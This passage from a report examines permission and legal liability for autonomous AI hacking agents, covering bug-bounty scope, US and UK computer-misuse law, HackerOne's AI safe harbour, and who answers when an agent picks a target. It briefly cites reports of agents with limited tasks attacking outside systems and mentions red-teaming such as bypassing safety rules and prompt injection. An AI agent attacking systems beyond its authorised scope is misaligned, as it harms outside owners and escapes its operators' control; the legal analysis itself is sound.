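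An agent can stay within its technical limits and still lack the owner's permission. Companies give permission in three main ways.

| Permission | Who may test | What the owner sets out | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A named firm | Systems, dates, methods and handling of data | A fee |
| Bug-bounty programme | Anyone who meets its conditions | Eligible systems and rules of conduct | Rewards for valid findings |
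| Disclosure policy | Anyone who follows its terms | How to report flaws, and often what testing is allowed | Usually none |

A contract suits an autonomous agent best, because both sides can agree in advance on what the agent may do. Public programmes often restrict such tools. pwnkit examined 590 programmes on HackerOne and found that 131 banned automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 did not mention it and two expressly allowed it. The company sorted the policies by keyword, so some may be in the wrong group. It warns against assuming that a policy allows automated testing because it does not mention it.

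Software can also misread a programme's scope. pwnkit found 23 paid programmes with no usable machine-readable list of systems, in some cases because the details were only in the written policy. An agent that guesses could attack the wrong system, so a person should read the policy before the run. Code.org's *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to email before continuing if they are unsure whether their work is allowed. An agent that is unsure should likewise stop and ask a person.

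Disagreements can remain even when a programme exists, as they did over whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli and whether Cathedral followed Anthropic's rules.

### Computer-misuse law and safe harbours

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits various kinds of unauthorised access to computers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), liability requires that a person acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. The Act also lets victims sue for certain losses.

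*Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) sets out the three elements of the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person must make a computer do something intending to gain access to a program or data, the access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this. A tester with good motives can therefore commit the basic offence without damaging anything. The Act also covers knowingly unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, if the person intended the damage or was reckless about it.

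The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. The policy does not prevent a system's owner from suing.

The British government proposed reforms in May 2026. Campaigners want a public-interest defence written into the law, according to Computer Weekly. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

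Companies can reduce the legal risk to researchers by offering a safe harbour that recognises good-faith research as authorised. HackerOne has offered standard wording for conventional software since 2022 and added a version for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt the AI version also exempt researchers from some terms of service and promise to support them if a third party brings a claim.

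The AI version covers tests of a model's behaviour, such as attempts to bypass its safety rules, while the older one covers websites, endpoints and other software. HackerOne lets companies adopt either or both, so a researcher who wants to test the contract assistant for prompt injection and SQL injection should check that the company has adopted both versions.

Neither promise adds systems to a programme's scope. The AI version applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so it may not cover a model hosted by another company. Support against a third party's claim is useful, but the third party can still make the claim.

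### Who answers for a target the agent chose

CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but a person approved the choice. Alston & Bird expect US courts to treat an agent as a tool when its user deliberately directs it to break in. On that view, the person who approves an agent's suggestion is responsible for it, because the agent has no authority to give itself permission.

Responsibility is less clear when the instructions are vague. If someone tells an agent to find a company with poor security and prove it, a court might ask whether an unauthorised break-in was a foreseeable result. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning how an agent gets its results as if they had known.

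Prosecutors would have the most difficulty when an agent with a clear, limited task attacks an outside system anyway. Alston & Bird think criminal intent would be difficult to prove if nobody could reasonably have expected the attack. Their analysis assumes that the agent or model has no record of similar incidents. After the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, anyone who runs the same models without network limits will find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking under the federal Act.

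Victims can also sue the agent's operator. In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system now generally cannot escape civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court over an AI browser that entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' consent. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims because it had expressly withdrawn permission. It issued a preliminary injunction, which was on hold pending appeal as of July 2026. The case suggests that a customer's password may not be enough to authorise an agent's access to another company's system. A firm that tests the contract assistant should therefore get permission from the supplier-data service as well as from its client.

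The organisation that runs the agent should expect to be held responsible for which systems it attacks, even if criminal guilt would be hard to prove. The client may share responsibility if it listed a system it had no right to include. A contract can settle which of them pays for the damage, but it cannot give permission on behalf of an outside party that owns the system. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) similarly make researchers responsible for claims arising from their use of the platform's tools, as far as the law allows.
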